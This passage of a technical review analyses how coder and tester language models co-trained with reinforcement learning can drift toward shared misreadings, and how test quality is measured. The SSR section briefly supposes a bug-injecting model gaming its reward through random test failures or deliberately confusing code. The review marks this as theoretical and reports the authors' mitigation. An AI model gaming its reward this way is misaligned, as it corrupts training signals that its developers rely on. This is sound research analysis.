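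Real training differs from this model in several ways. For example, programs also contain unrelated bugs, and updates on one task affect others. Two other differences probably make the drift worse. First, a selector gives the minority reading no reward instead of a share. Second, GRPO learns from small groups of samples, so a reading can disappear from them. When 93% of programs follow the misreading, more than half of all groups of eight contain only programs that follow it. Even a trusted test then gives every program in such a group the same reward, so GRPO gets no signal to correct the misreading.

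### Tests written after wrong code

The model assumes that programs and tests share a mistake. This can happen when the tester copies the mistake from the code. Several experiments have measured how much wrong code affects the tests written after it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, write tests from different prompts. Averaged over three sets of Python problems, 72.4% of the tests were correct when the model saw only the task description. Adding a correct program to the prompt raised this to 73.9%, while adding a wrong one lowered it to 47.1%.

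Huang and colleagues conclude that models are less easily misled by their own code. Test accuracy differed by 17.1 points between correct and wrong code when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it.

A less reassuring explanation is that a model that has misread the task may write wrong tests whichever program it sees, so seeing its own wrong program adds no new error. The difference in accuracy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It is also a noisy average, since on HumanEval the difference ranged from −42 to +41 points across individual models.

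Konstantinou and colleagues used newer models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that tests caught 14% of faults when written after the faulty code and 25% when written first. They selected subtle faults by generating ten programs per task and keeping the faulty one that failed the fewest reference tests, so these low rates don't apply to ordinary bugs. But the tests written first still missed three quarters of the faults, so hiding the code removes only part of the problem.

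Tests can miss a fault without sharing the program's misreading. A suite of tests like [1, 2, 3] also misses program C, which ignores "distinct", even though all the expected answers are correct. To distinguish weak tests from tests that expect the buggy output, an experiment has to run each test on both the faulty program and a corrected version.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how often generated tests copy real bugs from open-source Java projects. The study used 318 methods that had both a buggy and a fixed version, and 11 models, two of them with and without step-by-step reasoning. A test is "misguided" if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and "effective" if it does the reverse. About 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed version, so they had not copied the bug.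 Counting every test that accepts wrong code, as Huang and colleagues did in part of their analysis, therefore greatly overstates how often tests copy bugs.

The reward margin $\mu$ for the fixed program against the buggy one is the effective share minus the misguided share. The last column of this table shows that difference, calculated from the averages that Zhao and colleagues report.

| What the tester sees | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Margin (points) |
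|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% | +8.05 |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | −0.86 |
| Buggy code and a description written from it | 3.80% | 3.17% | −0.63 |
| Only the description written from the buggy code | 2.69% | 4.50% | +1.81 |
| Neither the code nor a description | 1.62% | 2.52% | +0.90 |

When the tester was shown the buggy code, the average margin was slightly negative, so choosing code by the number of tests passed would tend to favor the buggy version over the fixed one. Adding a description of what the code was meant to do barely helped while the code remained visible, but showing only the description made the margin positive again. Liang and colleagues point out that a description generated from buggy code isn't independent evidence of what the program should do. It can reproduce the bug, which may be why the share of misguided tests stayed above that in the last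 row.

Models that wrote many effective tests from fixed code also tended to write many misguided ones from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two counts. This is partly because some models write more tests than others, but the correlation between the percentages was still 0.72. Models that reasoned step by step were misguided more often than those that didn't (4.61% against 2.94%). Perhaps a model that understands code well is better at working out what a buggy program returns. However, Huang and colleagues found no strong link between coding ability and being misled, so it isn't clear that stronger models are more easily misled.

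In these Java experiments, the tester had no separate task description and had to infer the method's purpose from its surroundings. A tester in a co-training system reads the task, which should make it less dependent on the code. Still, the results are a good reason to be cautious about white-box testing without a reference solution. CURE and ZeroCoder avoid direct copying because their testers never see the programs.

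### The same mistake without copying

Hiding the code doesn't make the tests independent of its bugs. In the last row of the table, the model was given the method's name, its parameters and the rest of the class, but neither the buggy code nor a description of it. About 40% of the tests that distinguished the buggy version from the correct one still expected the buggy behaviour. Human programmers had made the same mistakes when they wrote the code. Other methods in the class may have revealed some of the buggy behaviour, but some mistakes are evidently natural to make, and overlooking "distinct" is probably one of them.

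Programs written by language models may share more of these mistakes than programs written by people. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) finds that the models' errors are much more alike than human errors. Agreement rewards assume that wrong programs fail in different ways, and this finding makes that assumption less plausible. It also suggests that using a tester from a different model family may help less than hoped.

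The clustering doesn't show how often a program and a test share an error, though. The paper also reports that generated test suites miss many more bugs in human programs than they appear to miss in model-written ones. This suggests that generated tests are suited to catching typical model errors, which is what a coder–tester system needs. But they may miss more bugs in model-written programs than it appears, because a count based on a test suite leaves out any errors the suite doesn't detect. When the researchers submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests, LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

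### CoSPlay's attempt to break the agreement

Hu and colleagues designed part of CoSPlay to deal with "spurious coupling", in which wrong tests agree with wrong code. In each round of revision, a refresh step finds the test with the lowest pass rate above zero. The model receives this test and the programs that pass it, and writes a new test that should avoid the same agreement. In the repair step that follows, the model rewrites the programs that fail the test with the highest pass rate below 100%.

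The refresh step relies on wrong tests usually matching a particular mistake that only a few programs make. In one of the two cases Hu and colleagues give, the task is to find the largest number of rectangles that overlap at any point. For one set of five rectangles, the right answer is 4, but both the test and a wrong program gave 3. The replacement test expected 3 for a new input where the right answer is 2. The wrong program returned 4 and failed, so it no longer agreed with the test. But the new test was also wrong, so a correct program would fail it too.

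In the other case, the task is to decide whether swapping the numbers in one list can make each of them no larger than its counterpart in a second list. The first list contained 999999999 and the second contained nothing above 5, so the correct answer is no. The test's expected answer was yes, so the wrong program, which printed yes, passed and a correct reference program failed. This time the replacement test had the right answer.

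Both cases show that wrong tests can reward wrong code, but neither is necessarily a shared misreading. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers match. The shared answer of 3 in the rectangle problem could also be a coincidence, since the program and the test disagreed on the next input. The refresh step can break a coincidental match by trying another input, but a real misreading would recur in the new test.

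CoSPlay's rules could even remove the right answer in the misread example. All six programs pass the two ordinary tests, four pass each wrong test, and only two pass [5, 5, 3] with expected output 3. The refresh step therefore selects that last test for replacement, although it is the only one that exposes the misreading, and shows the model the two correct programs as the agreement to avoid. Unless the replacement test has a higher pass rate, the repair step then chooses a wrong test and has the model change the two correct programs until they pass it.

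CoSPlay's voting on expected outputs has a similar effect. The system generates each output four times and keeps the test only if at least three answers match. If the model ignores "distinct" two times out of three, the wrong answer gets at least three votes 59% of the time and the right one 11%, so 84% of the kept tests contain the misreading.

These rules work well on average. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CoSPlay raised test accuracy over four benchmarks from 14.6% to 78.3%, and leaving out the refresh step made the final choice of program worse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the test with the lowest support isn't necessarily wrong, and they expect the method to fail mainly when a model is too weak for the benchmark. But the threshold for test accuracy applies to each task separately, so a model that is above it on average can still fall below it on the tasks it misreads.

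### Why rising scores don't settle the question

There is evidence that most bugs are not shared. When Hu and colleagues grouped CoSPlay's best-scoring programs by their outputs on random inputs, the wrong programs were mostly alone or in pairs, while correct programs formed large groups. Larger groups were also more accurate for both the 7B and 14B models. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), which presents a test generator called ConVerTest, reports that checking tests against candidate programs improved test validity by 7 to 39% over voting alone. ZeroCoder, which can train on agreement without labels, improved held-out code scores with every selector Fan and colleagues tried.

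This is strong evidence that agreement is useful on most tasks, but much weaker evidence against drift, because the model of drift also predicts rising averages. The process that spreads a misreading on some tasks removes it on tasks where the correct reading has the majority.

For example, suppose that a coder and tester misread 80% of tasks only 30% of the time, and the other 20% of tasks 60% of the time. After five rounds with no trusted reward, the model gives these results:

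| | Share of correct programs before | Share of correct programs after |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks usually read correctly | 70% | 99% |
| Tasks usually misread | 40% | 7% |
| All tasks | 64% | 80% |

The average rises by 16 points, even though the coder almost stops solving a fifth of the tasks. A benchmark that reports only the average would show the improvement but not this decline.

Benchmarks make the loss even harder to see. Benchmark designers usually try to remove ambiguous tasks, so the tasks most exposed to drift may be rare in benchmarks. And if a benchmark's tests don't include the disputed input, programs that misread the task count as correct. For example, if the only tests are [1, 2, 3] and [7, 2, 9, 4], a coder that has learned to ignore "distinct" passes them all.

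The number of tasks a model can solve at least once in many attempts is more informative, because it falls when a rare correct reading of a task disappears. It fell in Launer and colleagues' experiment with majority votes on program outputs, even though accuracy per attempt rose. That system had no tester, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that it occurs between a coder and a tester.

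Of the co-training experiments described so far, the one by Fan and colleagues comes closest to measuring the drift. They tracked how often the programs chosen by ZeroCoder's selectors failed the official tests, and found that the failure rate sometimes rose during training. But this rate is an average over 300 training tasks, and it includes wrong choices made for any reason, not only shared misreadings.

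Measuring this directly would require a set of tasks with two known readings, chosen before training starts. Researchers could count how many programs and how many tests follow each reading at several points during training, then repeat the run with the test generator frozen. If the misreading grew only on tasks where it began as the majority reading, and grew faster when the test generator was also learning, that would be good evidence that the two generators were drifting toward it together.

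## Does running a reference program settle the right output?

A coder and tester can settle on a shared misreading of the task because nothing outside the pair contradicts them, but a trusted program can provide an outside check. The tester writes only an input, such as [5, 5, 3], and the system runs the reference program on it and uses the result as the expected output. This removes mistakes in working out the answer, which cause most faulty tests, but it doesn't establish that the program does what the task says. Liang and colleagues write that running a reference gives a concrete output "under the reference assumption".

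### Exact outputs from a wrong program

Suppose the reference for the second-largest-distinct-value task is program C, which sorts the list without removing duplicates.

| Input | Right output | Output of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 |
| [7, 2, 9, 4] | 7 | 7 |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 5 |
| [8, 8, 6] | 6 | 8 |
| [4, 9, 9] | 4 | 9 |

C computes all five outputs exactly as written, but three of them are wrong. Running C on more inputs would only add more tests with the same mistake.

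Under Code-A1's reward rules, this reference would train both models to ignore "distinct". Suppose the coder writes a correct program and the tester writes tests for these five inputs, with no stored tests yet. The correct program passes two of the five. If the tester predicts the right outputs, only two match the reference, and the suite scores 0.2 for validity plus 0.3 for failures, or 0.5. If it predicts the misreading's outputs, all five tests count as valid and the suite scores 0.8. The coder gets 0.4 for its correct program and would get 1 for a copy of C.

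Agreement tends to spread whichever reading already has a majority, but a wrong reference program can spread a rare one. In the simple model of drift, a misreading that started at 10% would reach 94% after five rounds if every test used a disputed input.

### Who wrote the reference?

Many human-written references come from programming contests. *rStar-Coder* (2025) collects 57,215 contest problems and keeps the 37,754 left after removing duplicates and problems with no reference solution. It then runs those solutions on new inputs and takes their outputs as correct. That is usually reasonable, but the *CodeAssay* auditors had to repair some reference solutions as well as tests.

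Running several references is a stronger check. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, includes a generated input only if three independent reference solutions returned the same output. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a similar rule for training data, which favours inputs on which many wrong solutions fail while the correct ones still agree. If C were one of three references and the other two were correct, C would disagree with them on [5, 5, 3] and the input would be dropped. Dropping it would keep the misreading from doing harm, but would also remove the test that exposes it.

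Code-A1's reference programs are less independent than the term "ground truth" suggests, because they were selected for passing tests written by the same model that wrote them. The tasks come from *KodCode*, a collection that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built with GPT-4o. The model wrote a solution and tests for each question, and the pipeline kept them if the solution passed every test and the tests reached every branch of the code. Otherwise the model wrote a new solution and new tests, up to ten times.

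Xu and colleagues checked this method on benchmarks with trusted tests. On MBPP, it kept solutions to 80 of 90 questions, and 78 passed after a manual review of ambiguous cases. On LiveCodeBench, it kept solutions to 190 of 381, and 189 passed. This is good evidence that most of the references are right. But Code-A1 trained on tasks that KodCode labels hard, meaning that fewer than a third of the attempts produced an agreeing pair.

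Repeated attempts also add more doubtful tasks to the collection. Suppose that for some tasks, each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a correct pair and a 1% chance of producing a wrong pair that agrees. A third of the references kept for these tasks will be wrong, however many attempts the model gets. But going from one attempt to ten raises the share of these tasks that enter the collection from 3% to 26%.

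*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) is less favourable to model-written tests. It compared their verdicts on solutions with those of expert-written tests, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.07, compared with 0.77 between junior and senior human experts. The paper attributes the low agreement to missing cases. Kappa isn't an error rate, and it can be low even when most verdicts match if nearly every solution passes. But the result suggests that passing a model's tests is weak evidence that a program is a sound reference.

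Consensus is a third way to get a reference. *rStar-Coder* uses it for synthetic problems, which have no human solution. Its pipeline samples several solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and accepts the solutions and their outputs if a majority agree on all the test inputs. The paper reports that 96.8% of the outputs labelled this way were correct. Only 380,560 of about 1.57 million synthetic problems were kept, and *CodeScaler* (2026) notes that the discarded material often includes difficult tests. *X-Coder* describes voting among solutions from several different models, which should reduce the influence of any one model. It then picks the best solution by giving harder tests more weight and checking candidates on held-out tests.

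*rStar-Coder* states that its voting rule assumes wrong solutions make different mistakes. But programs that ignore the word "distinct" in a problem all make the same mistake, so for tasks that models tend to misread, a human-written solution is much more useful than another vote.

### A tester that writes only inputs

When Wang and colleagues had Code-A1's tester write only inputs, the coder did about as well as before, but the tester became much worse at writing complete tests. The full results for the 1.5B models, in per cent, were:

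| | Tester predicts outputs | Tester writes only inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Coder, HumanEval+ | 72.69 | 70.69 |
| Coder, MBPP+ | 63.33 | 64.47 |
| Coder, BigCodeBench | 34.82 | 34.60 |
| Coder, average | 56.95 | 56.59 |
| Tester, share of its complete tests that were correct | 27.05 | 11.18 |
| Tester, mutation score | 26.41 | 21.72 |

The coder solved about three fewer problems on HumanEval+ and scored slightly higher on MBPP+, so there is no clear effect on its code. That makes sense, because in both versions the coder trained on outputs from the reference.

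Wang and colleagues report that the tester moved towards difficult tests faster when it didn't have to predict outputs. Difficult inputs tend to have hard-to-predict outputs, and the evaluation required complete tests, which this tester was no longer being trained to write.

### Absolute Zero makes the program the task

One way to avoid a mismatch between program and task is to have no separate task. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model as both proposer and solver. The proposer sees a few of its earlier examples and writes a different program with an input. Python runs the program and records the output. The solver then gets one of three kinds of problem:

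- Deduction gives it the program and the input and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives it the program and the output and asks for an input. Any input that produces the output counts.
- Induction gives it some input–output pairs and a short message describing the program, and asks for a program that also handles hidden pairs.

Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer earns

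$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1 \\ 1-s & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so it does best with problems that the solver rarely but sometimes gets right. If two of eight attempts succeed, it earns 0.75. A solver's answer earns 1 if it is correct, and badly formatted responses lose points in both roles.

If the proposer writes program C and the input [5, 5, 3], Python returns 5. In a deduction problem, 5 is the right answer because the task is to work out what program C returns, not to find the second largest distinct value. Program C therefore can't implement the task incorrectly.

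The same problem returns in induction, where the proposer gets an existing program, writes new inputs and adds the message. Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on what the message contains. Suppose the program is C and the message asks for the second largest distinct value. If the visible pairs map [1, 2, 3] to 2 and [7, 2, 9, 4] to 7, they fit the message with or without the word "distinct". The hidden pair maps [5, 5, 3] to 5, so the solver succeeds only if it ignores "distinct". If the visible pairs include an input on which the program and the message disagree, the solver can work out what the program does, but it still has to disregard the message to earn its reward.

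It's unclear how often this happened. Zhao and colleagues did not report how many messages were accurate. The induction problems were useful overall, since removing them lowered the average score from 38.4 to 33.3 on mathematics and from 55.2 to 54.2 on code, but they did not report a run that kept these problems and left out the messages.

The main results were strong for a system trained without human-written tasks. The table gives the average percentage for three coding benchmarks and for six mathematics benchmarks, and the overall score is the mean of these two averages.

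| Model | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same after Absolute Zero training | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for comparison | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same after Absolute Zero training | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The trained coder model beat the best earlier model in the comparison by 1.8 points overall. On coding, it led a model trained on 12,000 curated coding tasks by 0.3 points, which is too small a difference to mean much. Most of its improvement on coding came from LiveCodeBench, where its score rose from 19.9 to 31.7. Those tasks are written in prose, so training on reasoning about programs evidently helped with tasks of another kind.

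Some of the gain may come from learning how to answer questions at all, since training started from base models. After training, the base Qwen2.5-7B matched Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the current model for new problems, the overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both were trained.

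### Existing software as the reference

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to Absolute Zero because a short program that a model invents contains only what the model already knows. They use real software projects instead. In their system, SSR, one model plays both a bug injector and a bug solver, starting from a sandboxed copy of a project with everything needed to run it installed.

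1. The injector explores the project, works out how to run its tests and picks test files that pass.
2. It writes one patch that breaks the code, by deleting parts of it or undoing past changes, and a second patch that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage.
3. The system runs a series of checks. Enough tests must pass on the original code, some of them must fail on the broken code, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. Restoring any one of the changed files must also make at least one failing test pass, which shows that each change matters.
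4. The solver gets the broken project and the second patch in reverse, which shows it the tests it has to satisfy. It gets no description in prose.
5. The system restores the original test files, so that the solver gains nothing by editing them, and runs them on the repaired code.

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector earns −1 if its bug fails the checks and −0.8 if the solver's repair attempts all succeed or all fail. Otherwise it earns $1-1.8s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Some of the solver's failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

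In SSR, the original code serves as the reference for the tests, since the injector can use only tests that already pass on it. SSR doesn't need anyone to supply issue descriptions or commands for running the tests, but it still depends on the test files that people wrote for the original project.

Suppose a project contains a correct function that returns the second largest distinct value, and a test that expects 3 for [5, 5, 3]. The injector might delete the test and the line that removes duplicates. The solver sees the deleted test and has to make it pass. If the project's developers had forgotten about duplicates and written a test that expects 5, the solver would learn to restore their mistake. It would at least see that test before starting, so the instructions and the reward would match, though a code comment containing the word "distinct" could still contradict both.

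Wei and colleagues left out prose descriptions because their quality is hard to judge automatically, but the trained model still improved on tasks described in prose. After 150 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter starting model, CWM-sft, solved 10.4 percentage points more of the issues on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points more on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a version trained on the same projects with human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. The standard error for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so the 10.4-point gain is clearly not due to chance.

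As in Absolute Zero, tuning the difficulty mattered little. An injector rewarded only for passing the checks did almost as well as one that also got feedback from the solver. The kind of bug mattered more. When the instructions asked only for bugs, the injector tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less from them.

### Invalid inputs, random programs and several right answers

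Even a correct reference gives no useful output for an input that the task doesn't allow, such as [5] or [5, 5]. In the *rStar-Coder* pipeline, GPT-4o writes two helper functions for each problem. One generates inputs of a chosen size, and the other checks them against the limits in the problem statement, such as an array length between 2 and 100,000. But the checker can contain the same misreading. If it requires two numbers but not two different ones, it will reject [5] and accept [5, 5]. C returns 5 for that list, while a correct program may crash.

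Random behaviour is another problem, because one run no longer determines the output. Zhao and colleagues run each proposed program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. A program that returns the result of a coin toss passes this check half the time, and one that returns an unusual value in 10% of runs passes 82% of the time. More runs would catch more of these programs but take more computation. The check is still worth having, because removing a similar one in the experiment by Pu and colleagues cut the solver's accuracy to below 1%.

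A proposer could also exploit randomness. Wei and colleagues calculate that SSR's injector would do best with bugs that about 20% of repair attempts fix. A test that passes at random 20% of the time would produce that rate whatever the solver did. Even a test required to give the same result on every run could do this by using the text of the submitted code to decide whether to pass. SSR prevents this by restoring the original test files, but the injector could hide the same random failure in the code and make the project too confusing to repair. These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their model found them. They recommend keeping the injector close to its original instructions and to varied real projects instead of training it until it has mastered the game.

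Finally, some tasks have several right answers, and a reference program returns only one of them. Liang and colleagues give the example of sorting records with equal keys. If the task doesn't specify how to order ties, a test that requires one order will reject a correct program that uses another.

Code-A1 can reject correct programs because it checks outputs for exact equality. For example, the task of finding all unique triplets with a given sum doesn't say how to order them. For [−1, 0, 1, 2, −1, −4] and a target of 0, the reference returns [[−1, −1, 2], [−1, 0, 1]]. A program that returns the same triplets in the opposite order fails, so the coder is rewarded for matching the reference's arbitrary ordering. Requiring several references to agree, as in *PROBE*, removes such a test only if the references order their answers differently.

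Checking whether an answer is valid is safer than checking whether it matches the reference output. For the triplets, a checker could ignore order. Absolute Zero does something similar in abduction by accepting any input that gives the right output. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal specifications, which extend such a check to every permitted input, but someone still has to remember to include "distinct" in the specification.

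## How can test quality be tracked while the tester changes?

Researchers can use a correct reference program to check whether a single expected output is right. But co-training changes the tester slightly with every update, so they also need to check whether the new tester writes better tests than the old one. Training rewards are a poor measure of test quality. A competitive tester's reward falls when the coder improves, and a cooperative tester's reward can rise because its tests got easier. A flat reward curve could mean that both models are improving at the same pace or that neither is learning anything.

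Training scores can mislead even when the tests never change. When Batjargal and Tomuro trained one model on three tasks, its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59% in the first round to 70% in the sixth. Its accuracy on HumanEval, which they kept out of training, fell from 79.9% to 77.4% over the same rounds. The drop is small, but the training gain clearly didn't carry over to HumanEval.

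### One suite, several scores

Suppose the tester has written four tests for the second-largest-distinct-value task. Program A is correct, C doesn't remove duplicates, D fails on negative numbers, and E misses the second-largest value when it comes after the largest. The last column uses the ZeroCoder example's three altered copies of a correct program.

| Test | A | C | D | E | Altered copies that fail |
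|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 3] gives 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| [−4, −1, −3] gives −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| [9, 2, 7] gives 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| [8, 8, 6, 6] gives 8 (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no credit |

Test accuracy is 75%, because A passes three of the four tests. The tester could raise it to 100% by switching to easy inputs such as [1, 2, 3] and [3, 8], which all three wrong programs handle correctly.

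The false pass rate is the share of runs in which a wrong program passes. On the three correct tests, the wrong programs C, D and E pass 4 of 9 runs, or 44%. Including the wrong test lowers the rate to 5 of 12, or 42%, which makes the suite look slightly better. A test that no program could pass would lower it further. The false pass rate therefore needs to cover only correct tests or appear next to test accuracy.

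Scoring whole suites gives a different result. If a program has to pass all four tests, the suite rejects every wrong program, but it also rejects A, which is correct. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of faulty programs a suite rejects alongside the share of correct programs it rejects, both of which are 100% here. They also suggest including correct programs that use different algorithms or make different permissible choices, which would expose tests that require a detail the task leaves open.

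The mutation score is 42% if it averages over the four tests and counts the wrong one as zero. The three correct tests together catch all the altered copies, for a suite score of 100%, but [5, 5, 3] catches them all by itself. Two of the copies mishandle duplicates, just like C, and the third always returns negative infinity. None resembles D, so the tester could stop checking negative numbers without lowering the suite score.

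Which tester scores higher can also depend on how many tests each one writes. With one test each, the 7B tester from Code-A1 has a higher mutation score than the self-play tester, 35.5% against 31.4%. With five tests each, the self-play tester leads by 55.6% to 53.1%. The ranking of the 1.5B testers also reverses. One explanation is that Code-A1's individual tests are stronger but overlap more, as its eight tests for repeated triplets did.

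Finally, a tester can be judged by how much its tests improve the choice among several programs. Suppose MaxPass uses the four tests above and breaks ties at random. The gain depends heavily on what the coder wrote:

| The coder's programs | Correct at random | Correct after selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, E | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| A, A, D, E | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| A, A, A, C | 75% | 75% | 0 |
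| C, D, E | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Wang and colleagues show the same dependence in the Code-A1 paper, using 16 programs and 16 test suites that 3B models generated for each problem. The testers saw only the task description. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks.

| Selection by | Untrained coder | Trained coder |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60.84 | 66.15 |
| The untrained tester's tests | 65.13 | 67.45 |
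| The trained tester's tests | 65.82 | 67.81 |

The same untrained tester adds 4.3 points to the untrained coder but only 1.3 to the trained one. Someone who tracked this gain during training, using each new tester to choose among the latest coder's programs, might wrongly conclude that the tests were getting worse. Comparing all testers on the same stored set of programs avoids this problem. In both columns, the trained tester is better than the untrained one, though only by 0.7 and 0.4 points.

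### Whose wrong programs?

In the example, the false pass rate on correct tests is 44% when the pool has one copy each of C, D and E. It would be 11% with ten copies of E and 67% without E, even though the tests are the same in all three cases.

Real pools contain many copies of E. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 554,056 wrong submissions to programming contests for *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* and found that trivial or repeated errors dominate such collections. On such a pool, a tester that finds only common bugs scores nearly as well as one that also finds rare ones. Their benchmark, TC-Bench, keeps 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems.

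To choose them, Luo and colleagues record in a matrix which official tests each program fails. They drop programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, which would remove E. For each problem, they then keep as many programs as the rank of the remaining matrix, looking for a set whose failures overlap as little as possible. They measure the overlap between two programs as the number of tests both fail divided by the number at least one fails. On this pool, the best combination of model and prompting method rejected only about 60% of the wrong programs.

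This removes repetition, but two different bugs that fail the same official tests still count as one. The pool also consists of human-written C++ contest programs, whose bugs may differ a lot from those of a language model. A pool of the coder's own failures is therefore better for checking whether the tests can reward this coder properly, while a human pool is more useful for predicting how the tester would do elsewhere.

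A high average can also hide gaps on individual problems. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, a test-generation method called SAGA caught 90.6% of the known wrong submissions, of which there were about 41 per problem. But it caught all of a problem's wrong submissions on only 32.6% of the problems. The second figure matters in reinforcement learning because the coder can learn from even one wrong program that reliably passes.

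### A fixed pool ages

To compare two versions of a tester, everything else has to stay the same, including the tasks, the correct programs, the wrong programs and the number of tests. Sol-Ver's evaluation fixes the wrong programs. Lin and colleagues had the untrained Llama 3.1 8B write 20 programs per problem and used each benchmark's own tests to find the failures, which gave them 400 wrong programs for MBPP and 400 for LiveCodeBench. They then measured how often these programs passed the generated tests:

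| Wrong programs that pass | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 12.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.8% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 18.6% |

The rates fell while test accuracy rose, so the tester wasn't rejecting more programs simply by writing more wrong tests. The coder's progress can't explain the drop either, because the pool never changed. But with 400 programs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points, so the changes after the first round are too small to distinguish reliably from noise.

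This pool's weakness is that its mistakes come from an earlier version of the coder. Suppose the coder has since learned to avoid the mistakes in C, D and E, but now writes program F, which removes only adjacent duplicates and then sorts. F returns 3 for [5, 5, 3] but 5 for [5, 3, 5]. It passes all three correct tests in the suite above and fails the wrong one, exactly like A. On the old pool, the correct program still passes a third more of the tests than the wrong ones do on average, but the reward margin against F is zero.

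A tester could therefore improve steadily on Sol-Ver's pool while becoming useless for the coder it is training with. Sol-Ver shows no sign of this, and its coder improved only moderately, but the published rates couldn't have revealed the problem.

Replacing the pool with the coder's latest failures creates the opposite problem, because the score then changes even if the tester doesn't. UTRL's tester, for example, found far fewer faults once the coder had trained against it. It makes sense to save wrong programs from several stages of training and run every version of the tester on all of them. Comparing versions on the same pool measures the tester's progress, while comparing one version's scores across pools shows how much harder the coder's mistakes have become to detect. Programs for these pools need to be checked with better tests than the ones being evaluated, or programs like F will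 count as correct.

### When accuracy falls and mutation score rises

In ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without labels, using a fixed setting of the B4 selector that they call B4(5,3). On LiveCodeBench, test accuracy fell from 84.4% to 68.4% while the mutation score rose from 6.2% to 20.1%. The table compares that run with three others from the same starting model.

| Training | LiveCodeBench accuracy | LiveCodeBench mutation score | MBPP accuracy | MBPP mutation score |
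|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 6.2 | 69.1 | 14.6 |
| B4(5,3), no labels | 68.4 | 20.1 | 70.9 | 35.7 |
| CodeT, no labels | 91.3 | 15.2 | 72.5 | 36.8 |
| B4(5,3), ten labelled problems | 82.7 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 36.8 |
| Recalibrated B4, ten labelled problems | 85.8 | 18.0 | 74.1 | 38.6 |

The evaluation covers 323 LiveCodeBench problems, so a fall of 16 points is well beyond sampling noise. But the same tester's accuracy rose slightly on MBPP. Copying may explain the difference. Many LiveCodeBench tasks include worked examples, and a tester that turns them into assert statements gets very accurate tests without working anything out. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 99.4% but a mutation score of only 9.3%. Its accuracy on MBPP was 72.4%. The 7B model's accuracy may therefore have fallen partly because it replaced copied examples with harder inputs of its own.

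Whether the trade helps the coder depends on how the system turns test results into rewards. Assume that wrong tests get no credit in the mutation score. An altered copy then failed a correct test in 6.2% of all runs before training and 20.1% after. If wrong programs behave like these copies, pass 10% of wrong tests and make independent errors, a suite of five tests would work as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
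|---|---|---|
| A correct program passes one test | 84.4% | 68.4% |
| A wrong program passes one test | 79.8% | 51.5% |
| Difference (the reward margin) | 4.6 points | 16.9 points |
| A correct program passes all five | 43% | 15% |
| A wrong program passes all five | 32% | 4% |

If the reward is the share of tests passed, the trade is clearly good. The margin nearly quadruples, and it takes about a fifth as many tests to tell a correct program from a wrong one with the same reliability. If the reward requires a program to pass every test, correct programs earn it much less often. Programs written for the same task are usually run on the same tests, so one wrong test would fail all the correct programs and leave GRPO with little or nothing to learn from. But the few programs that earn the reward are more likely to be correct.

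The trade is harmful on tasks where the code and tests are based on the same misreading of the task. If wrong programs pass every wrong test, the margin is already −9.4 points before training and falls to −11.5.

A single combined score can't show whether the tester improved, either. On LiveCodeBench, the average of accuracy and mutation score fell by about a point, but their product rose from 5.2% to 13.7%. Code-A1's mutation score covers only valid tests, so Wang and colleagues multiply it by accuracy to prevent a few good tests among many invalid ones from producing a high result. ZeroCoder's mutation score averages over all tests and apparently already gives wrong ones zero, so multiplying it by accuracy would penalise them twice. It's better to report accuracy and mutation score separately.

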